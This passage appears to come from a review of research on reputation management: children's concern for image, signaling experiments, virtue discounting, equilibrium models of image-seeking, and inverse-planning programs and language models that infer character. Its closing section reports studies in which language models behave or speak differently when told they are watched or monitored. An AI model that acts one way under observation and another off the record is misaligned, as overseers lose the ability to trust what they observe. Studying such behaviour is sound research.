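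The last experiment tested whether children would rather correct an unflattering mistake than a flattering one. An adult looked at a drawing she thought was the child's, and the child then learned that she had seen a different drawing, either much better or much worse than the child's own. Afterwards, the child could draw with her or play with blocks. Across all 64 children, 42% chose drawing when the adult had seen a worse picture and 25% when she had seen a better one, a difference that could be due to chance. Among the four-year-olds, the figures were 63% and 19%. Some of the younger children's own drawings were so poor that the supposedly worse picture may have flattered them. When the researchers left out such cases, the difference was significant, but they decided to do this only after seeing the data.

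In the larger sample in the table, the researchers analysed 100 children and excluded another 52, mostly because those children couldn't remember which toy Anne had watched them play with. Including the children who failed such memory questions hardly changed the results of the first two experiments, but it weakened those of the last two.

Children may try to improve their own image some years before they can predict that others will do the same, though the tasks used to study the two abilities are too different for a direct comparison. *The developmental origins of reputation management*, a researcher's summary of five studies with the psychologist Alex Shaw, covers 576 children aged four to nine. They heard about one child who wanted to be smart and another who wanted to look smart. From about the age of seven, they expected the second child to be more likely to lie about a bad test result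 and less likely to ask for help in front of classmates. Asking for help is useful for becoming competent, but it can make observers doubt that a child already is.

### Habits that outlast the audience

Even if actors care about appearances only because observers might reward or punish them, there are reasons to expect them to keep caring in an anonymous experiment. *Why humans might help strangers* suggests that people may behave as if someone could be watching because they can never be certain that nobody is. If being seen to be unhelpful is worse for them than helping unseen, helping is the safer choice. Jordan and Rand (2019), in *Signaling when no one is watching*, add that working out whether anyone will find out takes effort and can look calculating, so people may rely on the rule of thumb that their reputation is usually at stake.

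Jordan and Rand tested this idea with a game in which one player received 30 cents and could split it with another. Participants rated their outrage at a player who had kept everything. The players were anonymous strangers who could not reward or punish participants for their answers. Some participants could also share money of their own with somebody else. To an observer, sharing would have been a clearer sign of trustworthiness than condemning a selfish stranger, and condemning the stranger as well would have added little. Participants who reacted out of habit as if they had an audience should therefore have been less outraged when they could share.

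Participants who could share were slightly less outraged and slightly less likely to punish than those who couldn't. Across seven experiments with 8,440 people, outrage averaged 30 out of 100 among those who could share and 35 among those who couldn't. In four experiments with 6,076 people, participants could pay 5 cents to take 15 cents away from the selfish player. Of those who could share, 27% paid to punish, compared with 32% of those who couldn't. Having a second task doesn't explain the difference, because the chance to condemn or punish someone did not make people share less.

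In one of Jordan and Rand's experiments, the opportunity to share reduced anger at a selfish player among both likely sharers and likely non-sharers. The reduction therefore can't be explained entirely by people who refused to share feeling hypocritical about condemning someone else for it, though they may have felt this or sympathised with the selfish player. Jordan and Rand couldn't simply compare sharers with non-sharers, since the two groups may differ in how easily they get angry. Instead, about two weeks after the experiment, they gave 2,056 of its participants a new chance to share and used the answers to estimate who would have shared the first time. The reduction in anger was larger among likely non-sharers, and the effect on punishment was not reliable in either group on its own.

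Habits should matter most to people who don't stop to think about the situation, and the punishment results fit this. Among participants who got at least one question about the rules wrong, the odds of punishing were 59% higher when they could not share than when they could. Among those who got every question right, the odds were only 13% higher, a difference that could be due to chance. A test of how well people resist tempting but wrong answers to puzzles gave a similar pattern. In other experiments, where a future partner would learn what participants had done, being able to share affected careful thinkers as much as everyone else. Careful and careless participants also did not differ in how being able to share affected their outrage, perhaps because expressing it was free.

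The less careful participants may instead have misunderstood the game and believed that other players could affect their pay. In one experiment, only 58% of participants correctly answered that nobody could, although the wording of the question may have suggested otherwise. When the researchers excluded those who answered wrongly, the overall effects on outrage and punishment remained, but the effect on punishment within the less careful group was only marginally significant.

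People may also imagine themselves as the audience. When Jordan and Rand asked participants how much they had cared about seeming good to different audiences, the average rating was 3.4 out of 7 for themselves, 2.9 for other people and 2.7 for the experimenters. Wanting to seem good to themselves could explain why people in the bonus experiments gave up imaginary money to avoid favouritism that nobody would see.

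## Observers who suspect that the actor wants to impress

If the head of department knows that people behave better when he is in the room, he should give Ruth less credit for helping. He is then a sceptical observer, one who allows that she may be trying to impress him. A naive observer's average estimate of Ruth's λ rose from 0.50 to about 0.68 when she did the favour at a cost of 1, and fell to 0.17 when she refused.

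Suppose he now thinks that half of the people with a λ of 0 always help when someone is watching, while everyone else chooses as before. The chance that a person with a λ of 0 helps is then halfway between 26.9% and 100%, or 63.4%.

| λ | Chance of helping, naive view | Chance of helping, sceptical view | Sceptic's belief after help | Sceptic's belief after refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.269 | 0.634 | 0.274 | 0.536 |
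| 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.315 | 0.394 |
| 1 | 0.953 | 0.953 | 0.411 | 0.070 |

The sceptic's average estimate is 0.57 after help and 0.27 after a refusal. Help raises the estimate less because the sceptic expects more uncaring people to help. Refusal also lowers it less, because fewer uncaring people are left among those who refuse. The gap between the two estimates therefore shrinks from about 0.50 to 0.30. The sceptic is also unfair to kind people, because Ruth gets the same 0.57 whether or not she would have helped in an empty office.

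Public help still counts slightly in Ruth's favor, since 0.57 is above the starting point. It would count against her only if uncaring people helped more reliably than kind ones. If everyone with a λ of 0 always helped when watched, for example, the estimate would be 0.49 after help and 0.57 after a refusal.

Because the gain is smaller, a Ruth who doesn't care about Maria now needs a δ of about 3.3, instead of 2, before she is more likely to help than to refuse. Some of the people whom the head of department expected always to help will therefore refuse. But if he realises this, he should trust public help a little more, which makes helping worthwhile for some of them again.

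### Where the reasoning stops

To follow this back and forth, suppose that half of the people with a λ of 0 are image-seekers with a δ of 4 and that nobody else cares about appearances. Each row of the table starts from what the observer expects the image-seekers to do.

| Observer expects image-seekers to help | Gain in reputation from helping | Image-seekers then help |
|---|---|---|
| 27% of the time (naive) | 0.50 | 73% of the time |
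| 73% | 0.38 | 63% |
| 63% | 0.41 | 65% |
| 65% | 0.40 | 65% |

In the last row, the observer's expectation matches what the image-seekers do, so neither side has a reason to change. Economists call this an equilibrium, and they usually assume that people have already reached it.

Bénabou and Tirole, in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006), built the best-known economic theory of this kind. Their actor chooses how much to contribute to a good cause, a, and may receive a reward of y for each unit. Besides the direct costs and benefits, she gets a reputational payoff of

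R = x[γₐE(vₐ | a, y) − γ_yE(v_y | a, y)]

Here vₐ is how much she values contributing and v_y is how much she values money. Observers see neither, so they estimate both from her contribution and the reward, and E is their average estimate. The two γs measure how much she wants to seem public-spirited and how much she wants not to seem greedy, and x measures how visible her choice is.

People have a stronger reason to contribute when their contributions are more visible. If everyone wanted approval equally and observers knew this, observers could correct for it when judging generosity. But if some people want approval more than others, a large contribution could come from either generosity or vanity. According to Bénabou and Tirole, publicity then makes contributions less informative about generosity, which limits how much a charity can achieve by praising its donors.

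There can be more than one equilibrium. Suppose Tom's colleagues all have a δ of 1.5 and never make errors, and that 10% of them have a λ of 0, 45% a λ of 0.5 and 45% a λ of 1. A favour benefits the recipient by 4 and leaves the helper 3 worse off. If only those with a λ of 1 help, observers estimate the λ of anyone who refuses at 0.41 on average, so helping raises the estimate by 0.59. That is worth 0.89 to someone with a λ of 0.5, but before counting reputation she would lose 1 by helping, so she refuses. If those with a λ of 0.5 help too, only people with a λ of 0 refuse. Helping then raises the estimate by 0.75, which is worth 1.13 to her, so she helps. Two offices with identical staff could therefore have different customs, and a refusal would look much worse in one than in the other.

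Cognitive scientists more often stop the reasoning after a fixed number of steps. The actors in their models usually expect a naive audience, as in the first row of the table. This requires less of people, who may not know how common image-seekers are. In this example, the predictions would also be hard to distinguish from equilibrium once the observer is sceptical, because image-seekers help 63% of the time after one more step and 65% in equilibrium. But some people hide their good deeds, which an actor who always expects a naive audience has no reason to do.

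### Public and private good deeds

Virtue discounting means crediting an actor with less virtue because the good deed was public. Kraft-Todd, Kleiman-Weiner and Young, in *Virtue Discounting* (2023), tested for it in 14 online experiments with 9,360 participants. In a typical experiment, participants imagined knowing a woman who had done three generous things, such as donating blood, or three fair ones, such as cutting up food and letting the other person choose a piece. They read that she had done these things in public or in private, then rated her generosity or impartiality from 0 to 100.

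| Virtue | Private | Public | Difference (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both combined | 82.3 | 72.1 | 0.49 |
| Generosity | 84.2 | 71.3 | 0.61 |
| Fairness, meaning impartiality | 80.1 | 73.0 | 0.34 |

Participants still thought well of the public actors, rating them far above the midpoint on average. Kraft-Todd and colleagues suggest that participants discounted fairness less than generosity because people expect fairness of each other and it has a clear standard, so a fair person may only be following the rules. By contrast, someone can always give more, and giving can also advertise wealth.

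These pooled figures overstate the effect of an audience alone, because the first six experiments in *Virtue Discounting*, and some conditions of the tenth and fourteenth, also told participants the woman's motive. In the earliest stories, the private version said that she was especially generous when nobody was watching because this fitted her values, and the public version said that she was especially generous when others were watching because her reputation would improve. When the story gave no motive, the difference between public and private was 5.6 points, or about 0.3 standard deviations.

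The audience mattered less when participants knew the motive. Women who wanted a better reputation scored 2.6 points lower in public than in private, while women who acted on principle scored 2.8 points higher. Both differences were significant before a strict correction for multiple comparisons, but not after it. Observers seem to use the audience mainly as a clue to the motive.

In two experiments, some participants read a version that didn't mention an audience. They rated the generous woman about the same as those who read that she had acted privately, and 6 points higher than those who read that she had acted publicly. People apparently give less credit for public generosity, rather than extra credit for private generosity. The audience made no difference to ratings of fairness in these two experiments.

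The researchers also asked 4,087 participants why the woman had acted as she did. Participants thought that public actors cared more about their reputation and less about helping others or doing right. Statistically, the drop in principled motives accounted for 87% of the virtue discounting and the rise in reputational motives for only 13%. (The paper's general discussion gives 72% and 9%.)

Kraft-Todd and colleagues found this result puzzling, but it partly fits inverse planning. Ruth's wish to look good gives the observer another explanation for her help, so he needs less kindness to account for it, even though the wish itself doesn't make her less kind. Once he has settled on a value of λ, her vanity has no further bearing on how kind she is. If this account is right, though, suspicion of reputational motives should lower belief in principled ones, and an analysis that put the two in that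 order didn't support it. The questions also overlapped, because anyone who considers a woman generous is likely to agree that she wants to be generous.

How much people discount a generous act done in public depends on the act. In *People are More Skeptical of Others’ Public Virtue Motivations than Their Own*, Law, Wylie and colleagues asked participants to rate the moral goodness of 17 generous acts on a seven-point scale. When somebody else acted in public, ratings fell by 1.4 points for lending money to a friend and 1.2 for donating to charity, but by only 0.4 for holding a door open and 0.3 for staying late to help a co-worker. Few people would work late just to impress, so an audience may explain little of such behaviour.

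Children take years to become sceptical in this way. *No good deed goes unpunished* (Raihani and Power, 2021), a review of research on the social costs of generosity, reports that younger children see no difference between public and private generosity, but by the age of eight they reliably consider private acts more praiseworthy. Raihani and Power think this scepticism develops late because the reasoning is complicated. A child has to suspect both that someone's motive doesn't match their behaviour and that the person wants others to be wrong about that motive.

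### How much scepticism actors expect

In an equilibrium, actors know exactly how sceptical their observers are. Law and colleagues tested something close to this assumption with 903 people. Some judged another person's generous acts, while others imagined doing the same acts and predicted how observers would judge them. The first group rated public acts 0.64 points less morally good than private ones, but the second group expected a difference of only 0.30 points. The second group also expected observers to suspect them less of wanting a better reputation.

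These actors expected some scepticism, but only about half as much as observers showed. If this is typical, people will do more good deeds in public than the benefit to their reputations justifies.

The evidence for this gap is mixed. An earlier experiment with 457 people found no gap in ratings of moral goodness. A later one with 901 people found gaps in perceived motives and trustworthiness, but not in moral goodness. In the last experiment, 250 people made both kinds of judgement side by side, and the gaps disappeared. Actors may therefore predict scepticism more accurately when they have just been observers.

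### Red, Green and Purple

An observer may never be able to tell from public behaviour alone whether someone is kind or only wants to seem so. The caring actor and the image-seeker compared earlier were equally likely to do the easy favour when watched. If the head of department thinks Ruth is equally likely to be either, seeing her help doesn't change those odds. But if he learns she refused a similar favour when she was alone, the probability that she is the image-seeker rises to 73%.

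Btesh and colleagues gave 100 US adults this kind of comparison in their study of presentational goals. Participants read 16 short stories about three characters, Red, Green and Purple. In the first scene, Red and Green each choose between an apple and an orange in front of Purple, so everyone learns what the others like. In the other two scenes, Red picks a fruit before Green does, once while Purple is away and once while Purple is watching.

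Green always prefers apples, and Red does in half of the stories. There is either one apple and one orange to choose from, or two apples and one orange. The stories cover every combination of Red's two choices. After each one, participants used sliders to answer three questions:

- How does Red feel about Green?
- How much does Red care what Purple thinks of Red?
- What does Red want Purple to think?

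In one story, Red and Green both prefer apples, but there is only one apple. Red takes it when Purple is away but leaves it for Green when Purple is watching. Participants concluded that Red wanted Purple to think that Red liked Green, but were less sure how Red really felt about Green. The model gave slightly more weight to Red liking Green than participants did, because Red did give up an apple and the wish to impress Purple doesn't fully explain that.

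In another story, Red leaves the apple for Green when nobody is watching and takes it when Purple is there. Participants and the model both inferred that Red liked Green but wanted to hide the fact. A sceptical observer who expected everyone to exaggerate their kindness would have missed this.

In the model, Red imagines a naive Purple, who explains Red's choice only by Red's taste in fruit and feelings about Green. Participants are the sceptical observers, since they take into account Red's wish to influence Purple, and the model includes no further levels of reasoning. The researchers didn't ask what participants thought Purple would conclude, so the results don't show whether people expect Purple to be naive.

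The model's predictions correlated with participants' average answers at 0.88 for how Red felt about Green and 0.96 for what Red wanted Purple to think. For how much Red cared about Purple's opinion, the correlation was only 0.52. Some participants may have read this question as asking how much Red wanted to look kind. When the researchers adjusted the model for that reading, the correlation rose to 0.63. It reached 0.97 when they also assumed that about a third of participants followed the simple rule that Red cares a lot if Red's choice changes when Purple is watching, and otherwise not at all.

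The researchers made both changes after seeing the model fail and had not preregistered either. The figure of 0.97 therefore shows that a simple rule describes many of the answers to this question, but not that people used inverse planning to infer the strength of Red's concern.

They also compared their model with one that predicted answers directly from features of the story, such as how many apples there were and what Red chose each time. They repeatedly fitted both models to eight of the stories and used them to predict the answers to the other eight. The table gives typical results. The error measures how badly a model predicted the whole spread of answers, and an error of 1 means the model did no better than assuming every answer was equally likely.

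| Question | Correlation, features | Correlation, inverse planning with both changes | Error, features | Error, inverse planning with both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How Red feels about Green | 0.93 | 0.87 | 1.23 | 0.81 |
| How much Red cares | 0.97 | 0.95 | 1.52 | 0.73 |
| What Red wants Purple to think | 0.93 | 0.96 | 1.14 | 0.80 |

The feature model predicted average answers about as well as inverse planning did. It failed to predict their spread because it assumed that answers cluster around a single average, while participants sometimes split into two groups. For example, when Red hid a friendship, some participants thought that Red cared a great deal about Purple's opinion, and others thought that Red hardly cared. This failure favours inverse planning, but a feature model that allowed for two clusters would have been a fairer comparison.

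### Reputational motives on a game show

Observers also look for reputational motives behind selfish choices. Houlihan and colleagues showed online participants a player's choice to split or steal the money on *Golden Balls*. Participants judged how much the player cared about money, about fairness, and about what others would think of those concerns.

Participants thought that players who split were less interested in money than players who stole, and more reluctant to take advantage of an opponent. They also thought that players who split cared more about not seeming greedy, while players who stole cared more about looking like strong competitors who were hard to exploit. In each case, participants inferred both a real preference and a wish to be known for it, so they still credited a player with fairness when they suspected a reputational motive.

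The model made very similar inferences. However, the researchers asked directly about reputational motives, which may have suggested them to people who wouldn't otherwise have thought of them.

Houlihan and colleagues then used the inferred motives to predict which emotions observers would expect players to feel. The full model's agreement with observers was 0.85, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.66 for a version that included only monetary motives. That version left out both fairness and reputation, so the comparison doesn't show how much reputation alone contributed.

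Observers' judgements of a player's motives also depended on who the player was. The descriptions included a software engineer at Google and a city council member about to run for the state senate. A sceptical observer needs a prior for δ as well as for λ, and could reasonably expect a higher δ from someone about to run for office.

### When generosity makes people unpopular

Observers who are sceptical, as in the spreadsheet example, usually still give a generous person some credit. But Raihani and Power describe cases in which generous people end up worse off than if they had done nothing. They argue that this is most likely when observers suspect a selfish or strategic motive, or think that the generosity harms them.

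Suspicion alone can have surprisingly large effects. People typically judge someone who does good and profits from it more harshly than someone who does no good. The formula predicts this only if selfish people are more likely than kind people to do good, which seems unlikely in most of these cases. Observers may instead resent the pretence. Companies that give a business reason for their good works tend to get better evaluations than companies that give a moral one, apparently because they avoid looking like hypocrites. If observers do resent pretence, a model needs to penalize attempts to mislead as well as lower its estimate of λ.

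Observers can also dislike a generous person whose kindness they don't doubt, because she makes them look worse by comparison. In one experiment, players contributed to a shared fund and could vote to expel a member of the group. They expelled the most generous members as often as the least generous. One player complained of a generous member, "He makes us all look bad". Outsiders, who don't suffer by comparison, rarely punish generous players. Researchers who measure only how much observers like someone could therefore mistake envy for scepticism about that person's motives.

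Actors seem to anticipate some of these drawbacks. People who donate online are more likely to hide their name or the amount when the gift is especially large. Raihani and Power also cite an analysis of many studies in which being observed made people only slightly more helpful on average, though the effect varied greatly between situations. An actor can have a reason to hold back if the audience is likely to be suspicious or envious.

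### What a sceptical observer should look for

The most useful evidence is an act that a kind person would do and an image-seeker wouldn't. If the head of department finds out by accident that Ruth fixed the spreadsheet while she was alone, and he is sure she didn't expect him to find out, he can raise his estimate to 0.68 without lowering it in case she wanted to impress.

Some public virtue seems to depend on an audience. Postal voting made it easier to vote in Switzerland, but neighbours could no longer see who had voted. According to Bénabou and Tirole, overall turnout didn't rise, and it fell in small communities. They also report that typically less than 1% of donations are anonymous, although people admire anonymous gifts most.

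An anonymous donor's friends may know both that she gave and that she hid her name from the public. Theorists call this burying a signal, and it can do more than a public gift to impress the few people whose opinion she values. An observer who hears about an anonymous gift should therefore consider how he came to hear about it.

Indirect kindness, such as leaving someone else a choice of snacks, is useful for a different reason, which is that observers may not notice it. If Ruth expects only one observer in five to notice, her expected gain from a naive audience falls from 0.50 to 0.10, and an uncaring Ruth would need a δ of about 10 to act kindly. An observer who does notice can learn almost as much as if Ruth had acted alone. Raihani and Power similarly argue that discreet help, seen only by the recipient, can assure that person of the helper's commitment.

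Costly acts are less reliable evidence of character than they seem, because a high cost deters only people who value their reputation less than that cost. Suppose again that half of the people with a λ of 0 are image-seekers with a δ of 4 who expect a naive audience. They would do Tom's favour, which has a cost of 3, only 27% of the time. A sceptical observer who knew this would put Tom at 0.75 after he helped, and Ruth at 0.60 after her easier favour. But if the image-seekers would help at any cost when watched, the observer should put both of them at about 0.57.

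An act can also be unprofitable in the sense that it brings no reward. Rewards make motives harder to judge, and Bénabou and Tirole use this to explain why schoolchildren collecting for charity raised less money when they were paid according to results. Refusing the payment may not remove the doubt, because observers who suspect that the actor cares about appearances may take the refusal as another attempt to impress. The theory predicts that some people will accept rewards for this reason.

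When people know what behaviour observers prefer, those who want to impress can imitate it. People already favour charitable activities that are painful or difficult, and often give time when money would do more good. Modesty can also spread by imitation. In one study of online giving, donors who saw anonymous donations became more likely to hide their own. Where hiding gifts is customary, observers can infer less about a donor from an anonymous donation.

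## Tests with animated characters and language models

Researchers can't directly observe whether a donor chose her gift by predicting what people would think of her. With an artificial actor, they can specify the reasoning and test whether that reasoning is enough to create the intended impression. Success wouldn't show that people reason the same way.

### A robot that looks helpful

Chandra and colleagues built such an actor for their work on animation. They turned the maze from *Help or Hinder* into a kitchen, where a robot can push around a living cube of cheese that wants to reach either a pink tile or a green one. The cheese's attempts to move fail 40% of the time. The robot's λ towards the cheese can be −3, −1, 0, 1 or 3.

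An animator could simply give the robot a positive λ and let it choose the best moves. In one animation the researchers made this way, the cheese needed no help, so the robot went to the green tile and looked indifferent, even though it was designed to be helpful.

The researchers' program instead starts from the impression the animation should give. It generates 500 random arrangements of the kitchen and builds a 15-step animation from each. At each step, it uses the inverse planning model from *Help or Hinder* as a simulated viewer to calculate the probability that the robot is helping, given each possible move. It keeps the move that makes this probability highest.

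An animation's score is the sum of the viewer's confidence after every step, so animations that make the robot's attitude clear early score higher. Confidence levels of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 over three steps add up to 2.2, while 0.2, 0.3 and 0.95 add up to only 1.45. The program also lowers the score if the characters seem to move irrationally, or if the share of the cheese's moves that succeed is far from 60%. Apart from these penalties, it subtracts nothing for the robot's effort, so the score depends almost entirely on the presentational goal in the actor's formula.

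In the winning animation for helping, the cheese heads towards the pink tile, and the robot pushes it there and steps back. In the winning animation for hindering, the robot pushes the cheese into a corner and blocks its way to the green tile. The robot never stands on the green tile, which would have suggested it wanted the tile.

The same method produced more complicated scenes. For a plot twist, the researchers asked for a robot that seems helpful in the first half and hostile in the second. The robot pushes the cheese to the pink tile, then keeps pushing until the cheese is trapped against a wall. In another scene, the robot means well but misunderstands which tile the cheese wants. A companion paper, *Storytelling as Inverse Inverse Planning*, treats whole stories as ways to lead an audience through a series of beliefs.

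Chandra and colleagues tested the basic scenes by showing animations to 98 people online, who said whether the robot was helping, hindering or indifferent, or that its attitude was unclear. The table gives the average share of viewers who recognized the intended attitude.

| Intended attitude | Moves chosen for the impression | Moves chosen to reach the characters' goals |
|---|---|---|
| Helping | 73% | 6% |
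| Hindering | 62% | 29% |
| Indifferent | 73% | 75% |

The result for helping is good evidence for the model of the observer. A program that searches for whatever convinces a simulated viewer will also exploit the simulation's mistakes, so it could easily have produced animations that convinced the model but confused people. But the comparison with 6% exaggerates the benefit of acting for an audience. The ordinary animations began from random scenes, and often the two characters never interacted. The program, unlike a real actor, could choose the starting positions and even which of the cheese's moves failed. A fairer test would start both methods from the same scene.

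The researchers also made a hopping lamp pull a light box up a hill as if the box were heavy. The simulated viewer compares the lamp's movements with those of lamps pulling a light box and a box five times as heavy. The program adjusts the movements until the light box seems heavy to the simulated viewer. Of 35 human viewers, 96% thought this box was heavier than an equally light box that the lamp pulled normally. When the other box really was five times as heavy, 69% still thought the light box was heavier.

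These experiments show that the method can convey one character's attitude towards another and the weight of an object, but not that it can convey competence. The lamp's struggle could come from a heavy box or a weak lamp, and the researchers asked viewers only about the box. They also didn't ask which tile the characters wanted, although the simulated viewer infers this, and they didn't test the twist or the misunderstanding on an audience. They didn't ask whether a robot that helped the cheese would help anyone else, so its attitude towards the cheese may not count as a trait.

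### Programs that infer goals from stories

The simulated viewer in the kitchen works only because researchers specified every possible move and goal. Applying inverse planning to an ordinary story requires translating the story into a form a planner can use. Since 2023, researchers have used language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to do this translation.

In *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2023) present an early example and test it on stories about a game show. A player named Alice tries to reach a gold, silver or bronze trophy, sometimes behind locked doors. The language model GPT-3.5 translates each sentence into code describing the course, the rules or Alice's actions. An inverse planning program then calculates how likely she is to want each trophy.

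In one story, the silver trophy is three steps south of Alice and the bronze is five steps south. She walks four steps south. People and NIPE both inferred that she wanted the bronze, since she had walked past the silver. When asked directly, GPT-3.5 and the larger GPT-4 both favoured the silver. Across 18 stories, NIPE's answers correlated with people's average ratings at 0.93, compared with 0.66 for GPT-4 and 0.10 for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 did worst on stories with the unusual rule that a key opens only doors of a different colour.

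With NIPE, researchers still have to decide in advance what the story is about. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) automated that step too in *AutoToM*. Their program starts with the few hidden causes, such as what someone saw and believes, that seem necessary to answer a question. A language model generates possible values for each cause and estimates how likely each value would make the observed events. If the answer remains uncertain, the program adds another cause or looks further back in the story.

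For example, a florist called Kavya sees some fresh roses, and a monkey later damages them without her knowledge. She then starts arranging them into a bouquet for a customer's anniversary. The program has to infer whether she believes the roses are still fresh. Its first model ignores what she does with them and gives a probability of 50%, so the program adds her goal and her action. These are evidence that she believes the roses are fresh, because a florist who knew about the damage would probably not use them.

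The program chooses between models with the score

U = −H − α|M|

where H is the uncertainty of the answer (its entropy), |M| is the number of hidden causes, and α is a small penalty for each of them. This favours simple models that give confident answers, but a confident answer can be wrong. On five sets of test questions, the program averaged 81% correct, compared with 63% for GPT-4o, the language model it was built on. It averaged 83% when researchers specified the models by hand. Much stronger language models have appeared since both of these studies, so the results don't show that a current one would benefit as much from a separate planner.

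Neither program infers traits. AutoToM can add goals, observations, beliefs and beliefs about other people's beliefs to its models, but not λ or competence. Related programs don't infer traits either. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) describes a program that infers an agent's preferences. SIMPLE, from *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (2026), infers animated shapes' goals and their relations with each other. On 100 videos, it matched the judgements of 200 human viewers better than the other models compared. Chen and colleagues' study of intimacy between pairs sharing a burrito came closer to everyday social judgement, but intimacy is a feature of a relationship, not of either person's character.

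Adding a trait wouldn't be difficult in principle, since *Help or Hinder* already included a weight on another agent's reward. Marking the answers may be harder. A question about Kavya's belief has a correct answer, but how kind Ruth seems after refusing a favour depends on the observer's prior, so researchers would need human ratings for comparison.

### Language models as judges of character

Language models can also judge traits without an explicit planner. In *Explicit Trait Inference for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Abdurahman, Ishii and colleagues (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-8B, play 50 rounds of a game with a scripted partner. The partner's warmth was its chance of choosing to cooperate, and its competence was the chance that its chosen action succeeded, so an observer could tell whether a partner was unwilling to cooperate or unable to.

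After each round, the researchers asked the model to rate the partner on eight traits and give its evidence, then included these ratings in the prompt for the next round. In one game, the prisoner's dilemma, this raised the model's accuracy from 0.43 to 0.73 for cooperativeness and from 0.69 to 0.89 for competence, on a scale where 1 is perfect. With less consistent partners, the scores rose from almost zero to 0.49 and 0.71. The partners had known traits, so the researchers could measure accuracy without asking people. But how often a partner cooperates is easy to count, and the results don't show whether the model gives more credit for an act that involves a greater sacrifice.

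In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) compared five language models with people. In their story, a doctor discovers fraudulent billing and either stays silent or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. The table shows how much average ratings changed, on a scale from 1 to 6, when the doctor reported the fraud. The human ratings come from an earlier experiment with 125 people.

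| Judge | Moral character | Sense of duty | Wish to help | Hostility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | +1.23 | +2.55 | −0.01 | +0.66 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +1.12 | +1.74 | +1.74 | −0.20 |
| GPT-4o | +2.27 | +3.62 | +2.60 | −0.15 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | +2.21 | +4.95 | +2.15 | +0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.62 | +0.62 | +0.65 | +0.26 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +2.61 | +3.93 | +3.52 | −0.38 |

People and models both judged that reporting the fraud showed better character, but they inferred different motives. People credited the doctor with a sense of duty but not with a greater wish to help, and suspected a little more hostility towards colleagues. Every model inferred a greater wish to help. Overall, the models also inferred less self-interest than people did, so their judgements were less sceptical.

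The models' character ratings correlated with people's ratings between 0.90 and 0.95, but each correlation was calculated from only four averages. Llama-3.1-8B had a correlation of 0.92 even though it rated a doctor who stayed silent almost the same as one who went to a newspaper. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) made a similar comparison with Gemma 4 12B and four Claude models, and its title describes the result.

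*A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans* (Lerman and Dover, 2025) compared how far people and language models trusted someone after reading a description of that person's traits. One scenario, for instance, described a manager with high or low competence, benevolence and integrity. Describing the manager as highly competent raised ratings by an average of 3.58 points among five language models and 1.57 among people. People also tended to assume that a competent person was kind and honest, while the models treated these traits more separately. However, the models showed stronger demographic biases than people did, and some consistently favoured older and male loan applicants.

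The models also weighed traits differently from people. People's decisions depended more on competence and integrity than on benevolence, while the models usually gave more weight to benevolence. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) similarly found that GPT-4.1 trusted warm characters much more than cold ones, and that competence added little unless the character was also warm.

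None of these studies both varied how much the agent gave up to do a good deed and compared a language model's judgements with people's. Researchers could do both with the gifts that Horner and colleagues used. If a language model reasons about what the giver could afford, it should sometimes rate a $25 gift below a $20 one.

### Public and private choices by language models

If language models choose actions for the impression they make, they should behave differently when someone is watching. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested five small models in single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

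In half of the 1,000 test rounds, the instructions said that the choice was anonymous. In the other half, the instructions said that future opponents would see the choice, and that the model's reputation would rise by 1 for cooperating and fall by 1 for defecting. Each model also received a score from −5 to 5 that summarised its opponent's past choices.

Jung and colleagues divided the models into reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and ordinary instruction-following models. The reasoning models were Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Olmo-3-7B-Think. The instruction-following models were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and gemma-3-12B-it. The table shows how much each group's cooperation rate rose, in percentage points.

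| Models | Choice public instead of private | Opponent's score high instead of low |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 11.6 | 53.2 |
| Instruction-following | 3.9 | 37.2 |

The reasoning models cooperated more in public than in private at most levels of the opponent's score. The other group did so less consistently, and at some levels cooperated more in private. If each group's result is based on 500 public and 500 private rounds, a difference of 3.9 points could easily be due to chance. Both groups responded far more to the opponent's reputation than to how their choices would affect their own.

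The results show that telling some models their choices will be public can change what they do, but not that the models predicted what an observer would conclude about their character. The public instructions also listed the reputation points for each choice, which a model could have added to its points from the game. Against a cooperative opponent, cooperating would then bring 3 + 1 = 4 and defecting 5 − 1 = 4. Against a defector, cooperating would bring 0 + 1 = 1 and defecting 1 − 1 = 0. Cooperating would never score lower and would sometimes score higher, so a model could cooperate more in public without considering what anyone would think of it. It could also have learned from human writing that people behave better in public, and imitated them.

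Language models also change what they say when they have an audience. In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026), models under social pressure in a debate often moved publicly towards the position of a participant who mattered to them, but gave different answers off the record. The models had the same information in both settings, and the only difference was who would see the answer. This comparison therefore isolates the effect of the audience better than the public notice in the game did, but a habit of agreeing in public could produce the same pattern.

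*AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) found that models used different language when told they were being monitored, and compared this to human impression management. But when the researchers reworded the description of the unmonitored setting, the models' language fell between the results for the monitored setting and the original unmonitored one. The models were probably responding partly to the wording, since both descriptions of the unmonitored setting should have had the same effect if only the audience had mattered.

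A better test would keep the audience but make the choice uninformative about the model's character. Researchers could tell the model that future opponents will see its choice but believe a coin toss decided it. A model that predicts observers' inferences should then cooperate no more than it does in private, whereas one that follows a rule about public behaviour would probably still cooperate more.
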